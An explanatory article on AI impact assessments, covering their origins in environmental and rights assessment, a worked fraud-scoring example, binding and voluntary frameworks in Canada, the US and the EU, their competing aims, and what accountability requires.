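# The goals and normative assumptions of AI impact assessments

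## What is an AI impact assessment?

An AI impact assessment is a structured examination of how an AI system may affect people and society. An organisation carries one out while it can still change or drop the system. The result is usually a document, such as a completed questionnaire, a report or sometimes a score. Canadian federal departments must complete an assessment for their automated decision systems. The EU's 2024 AI Act, its general law on AI, imposes a similar duty from December 2027.

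Impact assessment is decades older than the AI systems it now covers. Its professional body, the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), dates from 1980, and most writers on AI use its definition. IAIA's *General information* page defines impact assessment as a structured process for considering what a proposed action means for people and their environment while there is still time to "modify—or, if necessary, abandon—the proposals".

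*A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) quoted that definition in its search for AI versions, and included only documents that gave practical guidance and were clearly meant for use in decisions. Of 181 candidates, 38 qualified. Yet the review concluded that these assessments are best understood as a means to stimulate reflection and discussion, which is much less than a decision to stop.

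"Impact" also has a technical sense here, which a 2009 IAIA leaflet defines as the difference between what would happen with the action and what would happen without it. So an assessment always has to compare the action with a hypothetical scenario in which it isn't taken.

### Where the method comes from

The first law of this kind was the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1 January 1970. *Assembling Accountability*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, recounts a 2014 case that shows how it works. Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of methane wells on 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. The company hired consultants, who recorded the condition of the air, soil, water and wildlife, graded the expected impacts by severity and recommended ways to reduce them. They also compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The federal Bureau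 of Land Management, which could have refused the permit, opened their impact statement to public comment before granting the permit.

AI frameworks have borrowed the baseline, the grading of impacts and the list of remedies from earlier forms of impact assessment. They have less often adopted an outside body that can withhold a permit. Data & Society found that many AI proposals let the organisation under assessment judge its own answers.

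Environmental assessment also showed that the list of impacts can grow under pressure. US authorities had long allowed harmful developments in already polluted places where disadvantaged communities lived. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes how opponents went to court over this and an executive order then required agencies to take environmental justice into account. The opponents used their procedural right to challenge incomplete assessments to expand what an assessment had to cover.

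Social impact assessment shifted attention from the natural environment to communities, though mostly without being required by law. The in-house form, which an organization fills in about its own system, comes from privacy impact assessment. US federal agencies complete one when they launch or change a system that handles personal information, listing what they collect and how they protect it, and they must publish the result. The EU's data protection impact assessment extended the duty to private companies and widened the scope to people's rights and freedoms, but it lets companies decide whether to publish.

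Human rights impact assessment starts from the perspective of the rights-holder. Companies usually commission it from outside firms, often after harm has occurred, as Nike did following allegations of child labour in its supply chain. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) argues that the EU's new instrument should draw on experience with human rights, privacy and data protection assessments.

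In 2018, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, working with the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, extended impact assessment to AI. Their *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) proposed a procedure for public agencies and likened it to the environmental impact statement. According to *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, the procedure was meant to help communities judge whether and where an automated system was appropriate.

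### The usual steps, on an invented system

Suppose a benefits agency handles 200,000 claims a year, one per claimant. It can check 8,000 of them for fraud, and each check delays payment by about five weeks. The agency now picks claims to check at random and finds fraud in 400 of them. A vendor offers software that gives every claim a fraud score, and promises that it will find 1,600 frauds with the same number of checks. These numbers are made up, but an assessment needs numbers of this sort.

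The team begins by describing what data goes into the system, who built it, which decision the score feeds and what the agency does now. For example, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, asks in its 2025 memo M-25-21 for the AI's purpose, its expected benefit compared with existing processes, and a summary of the data and its fitness for that purpose. By the vendor's figures, the score would delay fewer honest claimants than random checks do, 6,400 a year instead of 7,600.

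The team next considers who is affected. This includes claimants, the children and landlords who depend on the same payment, and people who may stop applying if they expect to fall under suspicion. The team finds a problem for claimants with irregular work, whose records the software classes as unusual. They make up a tenth of all claimants, 20,000 people, but half of the honest claimants the software flags, 3,200 people. An honest claimant in this group had a one in 25 chance of a delay each year under random checks, the same as any other claimant, and has about a one in six chance under the score.

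The team then lists the impacts (late payments, intrusive questions, public money saved) and judges how likely and how severe each one is. Severity is harder to judge than likelihood. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* considers how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. These factors matter because a tenant can permanently lose a flat over a payment that arrives five weeks late.

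Mitigations are measures that reduce the harms the team has found. The agency could keep paying claimants while it investigates, or remove the inputs that penalise irregular work. It could also keep selecting some claims at random, to check whether the score does better than random selection.

Then somebody has to decide whether to run the system, change it, or not use it. An honest assessment of this system might support running it or not, depending on how many frauds the software still catches after the agency removes those inputs.

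The last steps of an assessment are publication and review. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then post the final results on a public website in both official languages. They must update the results on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. In the fraud score example, the first review would show whether the vendor's figure of 1,600 was accurate.

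Frameworks divide these steps differently. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note of advice for EU-funded researchers, puts planning, scoping and risk identification in a first block, and risk analysis and management in a second. Every step involves a comparison with a world without the system, which nobody can observe. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the exercise as much as a thought experiment as an empirical one.

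### Audits, risk assessments and model evaluations

Three neighbouring practices overlap with impact assessment, and people often swap the names.

In an audit, someone usually independent of the team that built a specific system examines it and documents the findings. The Bipartisan Policy Center treats the examiner's independence as the main difference between an audit and an impact assessment. An auditor also needs something to inspect, while an assessment can start from a plan. The distinction is less clear for what the Center calls impact audits, which look at the effects of a system's outputs.

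Impact assessment is closely related to risk assessment, but the two can be told apart by whose risk is at stake. A company's risk register may list lawsuits and bad publicity but leave out whether a claimant can pay the rent. ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard on impact assessment, concerns effects on individuals and societies. According to the IEC (2025), one of its two publishers, the standard also explains how to fit such an assessment into an organisation's wider AI risk management. The Center's explainer makes a different distinction, in which a risk assessment looks for threats and vulnerabilities while an impact assessment also weighs benefits. That distinction is less reliable in practice, since the Government of Canada describes its own impact assessment tool as a "mandatory risk assessment tool", and the explainer itself treats impact assessment as part of risk management.

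A model evaluation measures how a model performs on tests, for instance how often the fraud score is wrong. OMB's memo lists pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as separate duties. The tests supply evidence, which the assessment uses to work out the consequences for people. A system can do well on tests and still cause serious harm. Data & Society gives the example of facial recognition. An accuracy test can reveal the risk that a mistaken match leads the police to arrest the wrong person, but it can't show whether the system, even when working exactly as designed, will frighten people away from a demonstration.

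### Impacts, harms and normative assumptions

Harm is the damage people actually suffer. An impact is an effect as the assessment defines and records it, and it may not match the harm. In Data & Society's hiring example, the impact is a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job.

Environmental assessment has had this gap between impacts and harms for decades. Assessors estimate pollutant levels in a river with and without a project. People care about those levels because pollution causes illness, spoiled crops and lost recreation, but as Metcalf and colleagues point out, the procedure does not measure these harms. They describe impacts as proxies for harms, standardised so that institutions can act on them. Harms depend on circumstances, so a single impact, such as an average delay of five weeks, can cover both a claimant who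 has savings and one who gets evicted. Agencies need some standardisation to make comparisons, so the practical question is how much information about harms the chosen measure leaves out.

A normative assumption is a judgement about what is good, fair or acceptable that a framework relies on, often without stating it. The fraud score example contains one. If the form records how many honest people the system delays, the software is an improvement, because the number falls from 7,600 to 6,400. If the form records the highest rate of wrongful delay in any group, the software makes things much worse. Both figures are correct, and whoever wrote the form decided which one matters.

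OMB requires US federal agencies to do an impact assessment only for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised departments that AI used to help evaluate job applicants generally falls outside that category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's reasoning that a decision has its own justification when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work.

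Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer guidance but objected to this part. Anex-Ries argued that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will probably strongly influence who gets the job, yet would no longer be covered by the safeguards. OPM's argument depends on officials reviewing the candidates independently, and an official with hundreds of applications may not do much of that. The disagreement is about how much influence a tool may have over someone's livelihood before anybody has to examine it, rather than what the software does, and the definition of "principal basis" is one way to set that threshold.

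### Who issues the frameworks, and which ones bind

Of the 38 documents that Stahl and colleagues analysed, all from 2021 or earlier, 16 came from academic institutions and nine from public bodies. Civil society groups and companies produced five each, and standards and professional bodies three. Most of that is advice. Among the best-known frameworks at the end of 2026, two impose a duty that already applies, and both address government departments:

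- Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada's AIA) is mandatory for federal departments under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The version of May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.
- The US rules in OMB's memo bind federal agencies, which must complete an assessment before deploying high-impact AI. Limited pilots and the intelligence community are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing.
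- The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), under Article 27 of the AI Act, is law but does not yet apply. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026) invites comments on the draft form until 15 January 2027, and the duty begins on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement of the high-risk rules partly to late technical standards.
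- HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is non-binding guidance that the Council's AI committee adopted in 2024. It followed a proposal from 2022, the *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022).
- UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment is a voluntary tool from 2023, which accompanies the organisation's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.
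- ISO/IEC 42005 appeared in May 2025. It is guidance, and ISO (2025) sells it for 181 Swiss francs.
- Company templates bind only the companies that adopt them. Microsoft published its own in 2022, and Facebook and Google have commissioned human rights assessments of their products, as *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* records.

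## What are AI impact assessments meant to achieve?

The bodies that issue AI impact assessment frameworks have different goals for them, often several at once. The main early record of these goals is the review by Stahl and colleagues, who searched academic databases and the web, wrote to 242 organisations active in AI, and stopped collecting in September 2021. The 38 documents they analysed describe the hoped-for effects of assessments but include very little about what happened when anyone carried one out.

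### What the early frameworks promised

Some authors began by identifying a gap, for example that technical tests miss social consequences or that no law covered the systems in question. They then named the outcomes they wanted, such as keeping the benefits of AI, understanding its effects, judging whether a system is acceptable, or promoting trustworthy AI.

Stahl and colleagues grouped the promised benefits by who or what gains from them. The system should improve because developers catch problems such as biased training data. The organisation gets better oversight, readiness for future regulation and, according to some documents, a competitive advantage. Individuals get stronger data rights and protection of their dignity and wellbeing. Society gets support for fundamental rights, progress on policy goals such as sustainable development, and less public backlash against new technology.

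Rights are the most common issue on the list. The review cites 21 documents under human or fundamental rights, seven under safety, three under environmental impacts and two under employment. These counts show only which issues the authors mentioned, not how well they dealt with them. But a team that used most of these forms on the invented fraud score would have had to think about discrimination, and could have finished without considering what happens to the staff who now choose which claims to check.

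A benefit to the organisation can also conflict with a benefit to society. In their review, Stahl and colleagues describe two extreme motives for doing an assessment. One organisation sees ethical concerns as a threat to itself and wants to avoid damage, while another wants to do the right thing. These motives can lead to different choices when a system endangers people's rights but is unlikely to cause the organisation any trouble. The reviewers found that the motive doesn't clearly show in the method, so both organisations could fill in the same questionnaire. They also found little mention of penalties for skipping the assessment, and most of the documents relied on persuasion.

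### What has changed since 2021

In a postscript covering developments up to October 2022, the reviewers noted that newer frameworks were more detailed, relied more on human rights and gave more attention to the law. The binding duties in Canada, the US and the EU continue that trend, but some requirements have been dropped. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a software vendor's guide, reports that Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law in May 2026 and left the impact assessment mandate out of the replacement. The US government has also changed the questionnaire behind its inventories of federal AI uses. According to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026), one deleted question was about whether an AI could act without direct human involvement in ways that significantly affect rights or safety.

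A newer review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), covers 226 tools for responsible AI, of which impact assessments are only one kind. It classifies them by who they are for and which stage of a system's life they address. Most are for designers and developers who are handling data, building models or testing them. Few are for an organisation's leaders or the people a system affects, and few address the early decision about whether AI would improve on current practice at all.

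Only 36.3% of the tools that Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence that their creators had checked their usability or effectiveness, and even a hypothetical case study counted as a check. This figure isn't a success rate for impact assessments. Stahl and colleagues said in 2023 that nobody knew whether assessments deliver the benefits they promise, and the newer review gives little reason to think the wider field has become much better at finding out.

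### Six aims and what each would require

The stated purposes fall roughly into six groups, and most frameworks name several. These purposes lead to quite different procedures if an organisation takes them seriously. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* notes, for example, that some of the 38 early methods stress public disclosure while others put internal compliance first.

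| Aim | Who assesses | When | What the public sees | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability to the public | The agency, then outside researchers and residents | Before purchase, and again at each renewal | The plan, the self-assessment and outside findings | Comments, a formal challenge, possibly a halt |
| Trustworthiness | The developer, with outside checks | Before release and after major changes | Evidence that others can test | People decide whether to rely on the system |
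| Protection of rights | A team with human rights expertise, together with affected people | Before first use, and when the context changes | Risks, safeguards and ways to complain | Safeguards, remedies or no deployment |
| Legal compliance | Whoever has the legal duty | By the legal deadline | Whatever the law requires | A regulator can check the file |
| Better design | The developers | From the first plans onwards | Possibly nothing | Changes to the system |
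| Reflection | Staff from several professions | Early and repeatedly | Possibly nothing | Discussion, and perhaps better judgement |

The difference between improving design and protecting rights becomes clear when a system leaves some people worse off. Suppose a fraud score delays fewer honest claimants overall but poses a higher risk to claimants with irregular work. A design team could reasonably report this as an improvement, but a team responsible for protecting rights would want a justification for the higher risk, regardless of the total number of delays.

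Trustworthiness concerns whether a system deserves trust, so it requires evidence that outsiders can test. Trustworthiness also has a commercial side. One of the 38 documents, a checklist from an EU expert group, presents trustworthy AI as the key to "responsible competitiveness".

Compliance encourages organisations to combine forms. In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), eight of 16 participants described combining data protection assessments with fundamental rights assessments. This saves work, and the two overlap. But one participant warned against treating them as identical, and another worried that assessing fundamental rights could mean "invading some other team's scope". A privacy team that does the rights assessment may find mostly privacy problems. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, an online course from the European Center for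 Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation, lists an exclusive focus on privacy among the signs of a weak rights assessment.

Stahl and colleagues favour using impact assessments for reflection, which is the most modest aim. They put less weight on precise prediction. This is realistic, because it is hard to foresee what a system will do once people start using it. But almost any meeting counts as reflection, so a regulator would have trouble enforcing a requirement to reflect.

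An impact assessment can prompt reflection and improve design without an outside audience. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes assessment reports as the prevalent way to communicate an AI system's risks and benefits to people in technical roles. Such a report may help an engineer fix the fraud score, but it will probably be of little use to a claimant whose payment is late.

### Two proposals from 2018

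Two texts from 2018 show how the choice of aim shapes a procedure. Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute in April, began with the public's lack of information. US agencies were using automated systems to assess defendants, direct police patrols and evaluate teachers, and few had any duty to disclose them. People learned about the systems from journalists, researchers and public records requests. The proposal had four goals:

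- The public should know which systems significantly affect people's lives.
- Agencies should become better at evaluating what they build or buy.
- Outside researchers should be able to examine the systems on a continuing basis.
- People should have a real chance to respond and, if necessary, to dispute a system's use.

The procedure follows from these goals. Before it commits to a system, an agency publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", so that outsiders can object if the definition leaves out something important. It then discloses the system's purpose, reach and timetable, assesses the likely harms and proposes a plan for giving researchers access. The public comments on all of this. If the agency has hidden a system or assessed one poorly, and won't correct the problem, people can go to an oversight body or a court. The agency repeats the process regularly, for example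 every two years.

Researchers would need access within about six months of launch because some faults can't be seen in individual cases. The proposal gives the example of New York's "stop and frisk" policing, where an explanation of a single stop would not have revealed that more than 80% of the people stopped were Black or Latino men. Agencies would also have to require vendors to waive trade secrecy over information needed for accountability, such as test results.

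The proposal includes a comment period because officials miss things. In Corpus Christi, Texas, the environmental assessment for a highway failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents later reached a multi-million-dollar settlement with the Federal Highway Administration. Residents could have warned the assessors, but the assessors might not have listened, so the proposal also adds a right of challenge.

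The design of Canada's assessment started from public opinion. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a short paper by Corriveau, a government adviser on AI, cited an Ipsos poll from May 2018. Only 22% of Canadians found it acceptable to use algorithms in human resources decisions, 28% to use AI to implement policies such as who can immigrate, and 30% to use algorithms to decide who gets support such as employment insurance. Corriveau concluded that technology was advancing without social acceptance to match, and that "if trust is lacking, ultimately the value proposition fails".

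The paper lists four merits of impact assessment. Assessments support informed decisions and protect societal concerns, make legal compliance easier, and appeal to public confidence when done openly. They also provide evidence of due diligence, which can limit liability.

The resulting tool was an electronic survey instead of the long documents governments had used before. Officials would answer questions about what the system does, whether its decisions leave room for discretion, and how people can complain. Each answer would raise or lower risk scores across five categories, and the total would place the system at an impact level from 1 to 4. Systems at higher levels would face stricter requirements, such as more peer review. Scoring was the biggest problem, and Corriveau admitted that neither of the two methods developed so far was optimal.

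The proposals also overlap. Canada planned to publish all results so that researchers and civil society could compare systems, and it listed openness to public consultation and external review as a goal. Reisman's team promised agencies more public trust and less political turmoil, and told vendors that openness could give them a competitive advantage.

The AI Now proposal and the process Corriveau describes differ most in what happens when someone objects. Under the AI Now proposal, an objection can lead to a formal challenge that stops the system. In Corriveau's description, a score determines what the department must do next, and outsiders can read the result but have no defined way to overturn it. Scoring is quicker and treats departments more consistently, but it leaves whoever writes the questionnaire to decide in advance which objections count.

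The two texts also imply different readings of the poll. If seven in ten people do not accept algorithms deciding who gets benefits, a government could choose not to use them for that. Corriveau's response was to align ethics and innovation so that acceptance could grow. There is a fair case for this, because the poll asked about broad uses, and someone who rejects "algorithms" in general might accept a particular system with good safeguards. But to find out, a government would have to describe the system to people and accept that they might still reject it.

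### Where the aims conflict

Staff have reason to be less candid in an impact assessment that will be published. Suppose the benefits agency's staff write that the fraud score will wrongly flag 3,200 people with irregular work. Publishing this would give those people's lawyers a document they could use against the agency. Staff can be frank if the assessment stays internal, but then outsiders can't check whether anyone acted on the finding.

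ECNL encourages civil society groups to use fundamental rights assessments in complaints, campaigns and litigation. This is sensible, but it also gives the organisations that write the assessments a reason to keep them as vague as possible. A regulator could partly correct for this by treating a vague assessment as a failure in itself.

The EU has settled on partial disclosure. Public authorities must publish a summary of their fundamental rights assessment in an EU database, but banks and insurers that are required to do an assessment don't have to publish the results. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the European Commission and the competent authorities can see. ECNL objects that this significantly limits oversight of police and border agencies. Some secrecy about policing methods is defensible, but errors in these systems can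 deprive people of their liberty.

The goal of reassuring the public conflicts with the goal of finding faults. The data analysis company Palantir supplied New Orleans with a predictive policing system free of charge, which made the system less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed it in 2018, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Reisman's team argued that an assessment before deployment would have subjected the system to more rigorous review and might have led the city to reject it. Anyone who wants accountability would consider that rejection a success, but an official responsible for building public confidence in AI might see it as a failure and be tempted to choose gentler questions next time. Stahl and colleagues raise the related worry of "ethics washing", in which companies use ethical language to avoid regulation and scrutiny. An assessment suits that purpose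 well because the same organisation carries it out and publicises it.

The prospect of limited liability gives an organisation a reason to do an assessment that it might otherwise skip. But if a completed form counts as evidence of due diligence, the organisation can benefit from having done the paperwork even if the assessment fails to prevent harm. This problem is more serious if a court checks only whether an assessment exists and not how good it is.

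Speed conflicts with consultation. Corriveau wrote that government has to move "at the speed of innovation", and a survey is faster than a series of public comment periods. The European Parliament wanted organisations to involve representatives of affected groups, such as equality bodies and consumer agencies, as far as possible. Masai, Carta and Arnaldi (2025) point out in *Governing AI Through Assessment* that the final Article 27 of the AI Act contains no such duty. The Act's preamble encourages participation but does not require it.

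Consultation does take time and money. Reisman's team themselves warned that outside review could become an unfunded tax on researchers and communities, and suggested funding it through a government oversight body. Even an assessment without public consultation takes effort. *FRAIA in action* (2024), by Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, reports on pilots of FRAIA, the Dutch fundamental rights assessment for algorithms. Some organisations that were eager to take part struggled to find a suitable case, because they couldn't always tell whether their technology involved an algorithm or affected fundamental rights. The report proposes a quick scan to reserve the full procedure for cases that need it.

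Masai and colleagues draw on technology assessment, an older practice of studying how new technologies affect society, to argue that participation has to begin early and can even stir up controversy if it comes at the end of development. This seems plausible, since by then the organisation has spent its money and the public can change little except details.

### Can an assessment end in "do not build"?

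The standard definition of impact assessment includes the possibility of abandoning a proposal, but many AI frameworks leave little room for this. Most of the documents that Stahl and colleagues reviewed began with the benefits of AI, contrasted them with the drawbacks, and presented the assessment as a way to keep the benefits while managing the risks. The reviewers call this techno-optimism and object that the world might be better off without some AI systems.

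Corriveau built the same assumption into a definition of impact assessments, in which they lead to recommendations on "how to deploy the initiative and under what conditions". The four-level scale is consistent with this, since systems at level 4 face the heaviest requirements but the paper describes no level at which a system should not be deployed.

The EU's approach is similar, according to Masai and colleagues. They place the AI Act within risk regulation, which generally assumes that people will use a technology and that regulators should fix its faults. The Act does ban some uses outright, but lawmakers make that decision, not the people carrying out an assessment. For high-risk systems, Article 27 requires a description of the planned use, the people affected, the risks, the human oversight and the mitigation measures. A risk may remain high after mitigation if the potential benefits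 justify it.

Others read more into Article 27. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) treats it as a model in which organisations reconsider deployment when they can't adequately control the risks. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, says an assessment must inform the decision to deploy, not merely justify it afterwards. The guide sets aside a separate phase for that decision, in which the organisation weighs the remaining risks and whether they are proportionate. A strong assessment also considers less intrusive alternatives, including "no AI". Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute adds that the team needs a mandate to advise against deployment. This is good advice, but the guide isn't law, and an organisation could meet Article 27's list of contents without following it.

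The AI Now proposal offers a different reason to refuse a system, which is that it doesn't benefit the people it affects. The agency has to explain why the system will have a net positive impact on them, given their communities' own goals, and the public can try to block a system that fails to benefit them. This is a harder test than controlling risk, because a harmless but useless system would fail it. As a working example of an outside veto, Reisman and colleagues mention Santa Clara County in California, which since 2016 has required its elected Board of Supervisors to approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it.

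The timing of an assessment limits which kind of refusal is possible. The EU duty falls on deployers before first use, when a provider has usually already built the system, so an assessment can at most stop one organisation from using it. A review before purchase can also keep an agency out of a contract it would regret. Preventing a system from being built at all requires assessing it while it is still a plan, a stage for which Kuehnert's team found few tools. Researchers have begun to examine whether assessments help stop systems. The interview guide in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a question on whether the proposed framework would help shut down systems "that should not be built in the first place".

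A reasonable argument against starting from refusal is that doing without AI also harms people. If the benefits agency rejects the fraud score, its random checks will still miss frauds that the software might have caught and, by the vendor's figures, delay more honest claimants than the score would. An assessment therefore has to examine the "no AI" option as critically as the software. It also has to consider other options, since uninterrupted payments might help claimants more than either the software or the random checks.

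Assessments of single systems don't settle whether a society wants a given technology at all. Many agencies could each approve a fraud score on good grounds without anyone having considered what it means for all benefit claimants to live under automated suspicion. Stahl and colleagues fear that impact assessments may even stifle that wider debate by offering a tool for dealing with the downsides. Technology assessment was an attempt to make institutions responsible for such questions. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the effects of technologies and identify alternatives, then closed it in 1995 amid political tensions. A European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices had 14 full members in 2025.

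## What does an assessment need in order to make anyone accountable?

Suppose the benefits agency publishes its assessment of the fraud score, including the finding about people with irregular work. A claimants' group reads it and writes to the agency to object. The agency doesn't have to reply, and nobody can make it change the system. Publishing the assessment has informed the public without making the agency more accountable.

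### An actor and a forum

Most writers on AI impact assessments borrow their definition of accountability from a 2007 article about the European Union, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. It describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

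People also use "accountable" to praise conscientious officials. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this virtue from the mechanism by which a forum holds someone to account. The distinction matters for impact assessments because an agency's care and good intentions are of little use to a claimant who thinks it has made a mistake if no forum can hold the agency to account.

Publishing an assessment gives a forum information, but accountability still requires somebody to question the agency and judge its answers. Bovens also doesn't count public consultation as accountability, because people give their views before the decision and nobody has to justify the result to them.

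The consequences only have to be possible, but Bovens argues that without that possibility the actor is merely volunteering information. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For instance, an audit office can expose waste but usually relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

This definition fits impact assessment imperfectly, because accountability mostly concerns what an actor has already done, while an impact assessment predicts what a system will do. Before launch, the benefits agency can justify its plan, but it can't yet answer for the fraud score's effects on people. For that, the forum has to compare the forecast with the results after launch.

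Data & Society applies Bovens's definition more strictly than he does. Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, and gives voluntary audits as an example. The Data & Society report argues that voluntary audits and transparency are not enough, because the organisation judges its own explanation. The stricter reading seems better for this purpose, since an organisation that volunteers for scrutiny can also end it.

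Still, publicity sometimes works without any formal forum. Metcalf and colleagues recount how the Gender Shades project, led by the researcher Joy Buolamwini, found that commercial facial recognition was least accurate on darker-skinned women. A follow-up a year later found significantly less bias in the products the project had audited than in others, though no regulator had ordered the companies to improve. But publicity only pressures companies that researchers choose to examine and that care about bad press. *A relationship and not a thing* points out that even the audits that made headlines depended on firms acting voluntarily.

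### How impacts drift away from harms

A forum also needs something to judge, and an impact assessment gives it a list of impacts. Metcalf and colleagues argue that these impacts are proxies for harm, which institutions construct by agreeing on what to measure. Several pressures, they argue, can lead institutions to choose measures that don't reflect what people suffer.

The argument starts with the need to compare different kinds of effects. Data & Society gives the example of Menlo Park, California, where in 2016 the city council had to decide whether to permit a large development and commissioned a fiscal impact assessment. The consultants translated effects on schools, street safety and jobs into a single measure, the effect on the city's budget. This made the effects comparable, but a development can leave the budget balanced and still make schools worse.

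The choice of categories also depends on who is accountable to whom. In 2018 Facebook hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar. About 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh, and critics accused the platform of playing a key role in the conflict. No outside body could demand a particular kind of answer. The consultants interviewed roughly 60 people in Myanmar and organised their findings by the rights in international human rights law. Under the right to security, for example, they included the possibility that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence.

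That describes a failure of content moderation, but the harm was that people lost their homes and lives. According to Data & Society, the consultants' report never used the word "refugee". Metcalf and colleagues credit the exercise and public pressure with Facebook's removal of accounts linked to Myanmar's military, including that of its commander-in-chief. But Facebook itself decided which findings to act on.

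Next, the available tools narrow the list of impacts. Researchers have developed many ways to measure whether an algorithm treats groups differently, particularly the groups that US employment discrimination law protects. Assessors are therefore likely to find that kind of impact and miss harms that have no metric.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software helps officials decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will report the child again if officials don't investigate, and whether the child will go into foster care if they do. The writer Virginia Eubanks objects that both outcomes are records of what other people did about a family, not of abuse itself. Those records reflect existing racial and economic bias. The software could predict foster placements very accurately and still miss a child whose abuse nobody reports. The county had to predict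 something it had data on, but an assessment that only checked the software's accuracy would also be treating reports and foster placements as if they were abuse.

Finally, people start to treat the measure as if it covered all of the harm. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of lead exposure limits. Regulators once permitted levels that later research linked to cognitive and behavioural effects in children. Before that research, an assessor could have recorded lead below the limit as acceptable while it was harming children.

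It is hard to tell whether an assessment's list of impacts is complete. An assessment is adequate if it detects the harms, but detecting the harms requires an assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this circle the "assessor's regress" and argue that only a legitimate forum can end it, by bringing developers, regulators, outside researchers and affected communities to a consensus about what to measure. None of these groups knows enough to settle the list alone.

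Consensus is a demanding requirement, and the paper offers little for cases where the parties can't agree. According to *A relationship and not a thing*, US courts often decide environmental disputes by asking whether the assessors followed proper scientific procedure, without determining what the project will do. This is less satisfying than consensus, but the court's authority ends the dispute even if the losing side still thinks the list of impacts is wrong.

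### Ten components and how they fail

Data & Society compared fiscal, environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy impact assessments and found ten components they all share. Someone has to decide what form each component takes, and each can go wrong in a different way.

The *source of legitimacy* is the reason anyone should treat the process as binding. US environmental assessment gets its legitimacy from an act of Congress. Human rights impact assessment draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which doesn't oblige companies to assess anything. Even a binding law can fail if it is too vague, nobody funds the work, or the parties disagree about the assessment's purpose.

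The choice of *actors and forum* determines who answers to whom. Accountability fails when one organisation plays both roles, or when an outside forum has no power to require changes. A less obvious failure is what scholars of regulation call legal endogeneity, in which a regulator tells companies to demonstrate compliance but lets them choose how, and the companies' own checklists gradually become the accepted meaning of the law.

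The *triggering event* determines which projects need an assessment. Broad exemptions encourage organisations to describe their projects in ways that avoid the trigger. Timing also matters. US agencies can do a privacy assessment at any point before launch, and critics worry that if they wait too long, the design will be hard to change.

The *time frame* covers when the assessment happens and whether anyone repeats it. An assessment may come before the important design decisions, or so late that it can only explain damage already done. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* uses credit scores to show why a single assessment isn't enough. Financial institutions developed the scores for trading debt, but landlords and insurers now use them too. An assessment confined to the original purpose would not have covered someone who can't rent a flat because of a low score.

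*Public access* determines who can read the assessment and the evidence behind it. A long technical document can shut out most readers as effectively as secrecy does. Outsiders who understand a system can be very useful. When Germany's public health authority planned a contact-tracing app in April 2020, an interest group published its own data protection impact assessment and scientists signed a critical open letter. The authority then changed how the app would handle data.

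*Public consultation* determines whose evidence and objections the assessors hear. It can become a formality, or it can demand unpaid work from people with little time. Those most at risk may not know the process exists. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* warns that consultation can become a show of concern for the people affected.

The *method* determines what evidence counts. A purely technical method leaves out people's experience of the system, and a purely social one may rest on a misunderstanding of how the system works. Data & Society is particularly critical of checklists and closed questionnaires, which give the developers who fill them in no reason to look for harms that aren't already listed.

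The *assessors* carry out the assessment. They may lack the expertise to do it, or the vendor may refuse to show them the design. Outside consultants aren't automatically independent, since they may want the client to hire them again.

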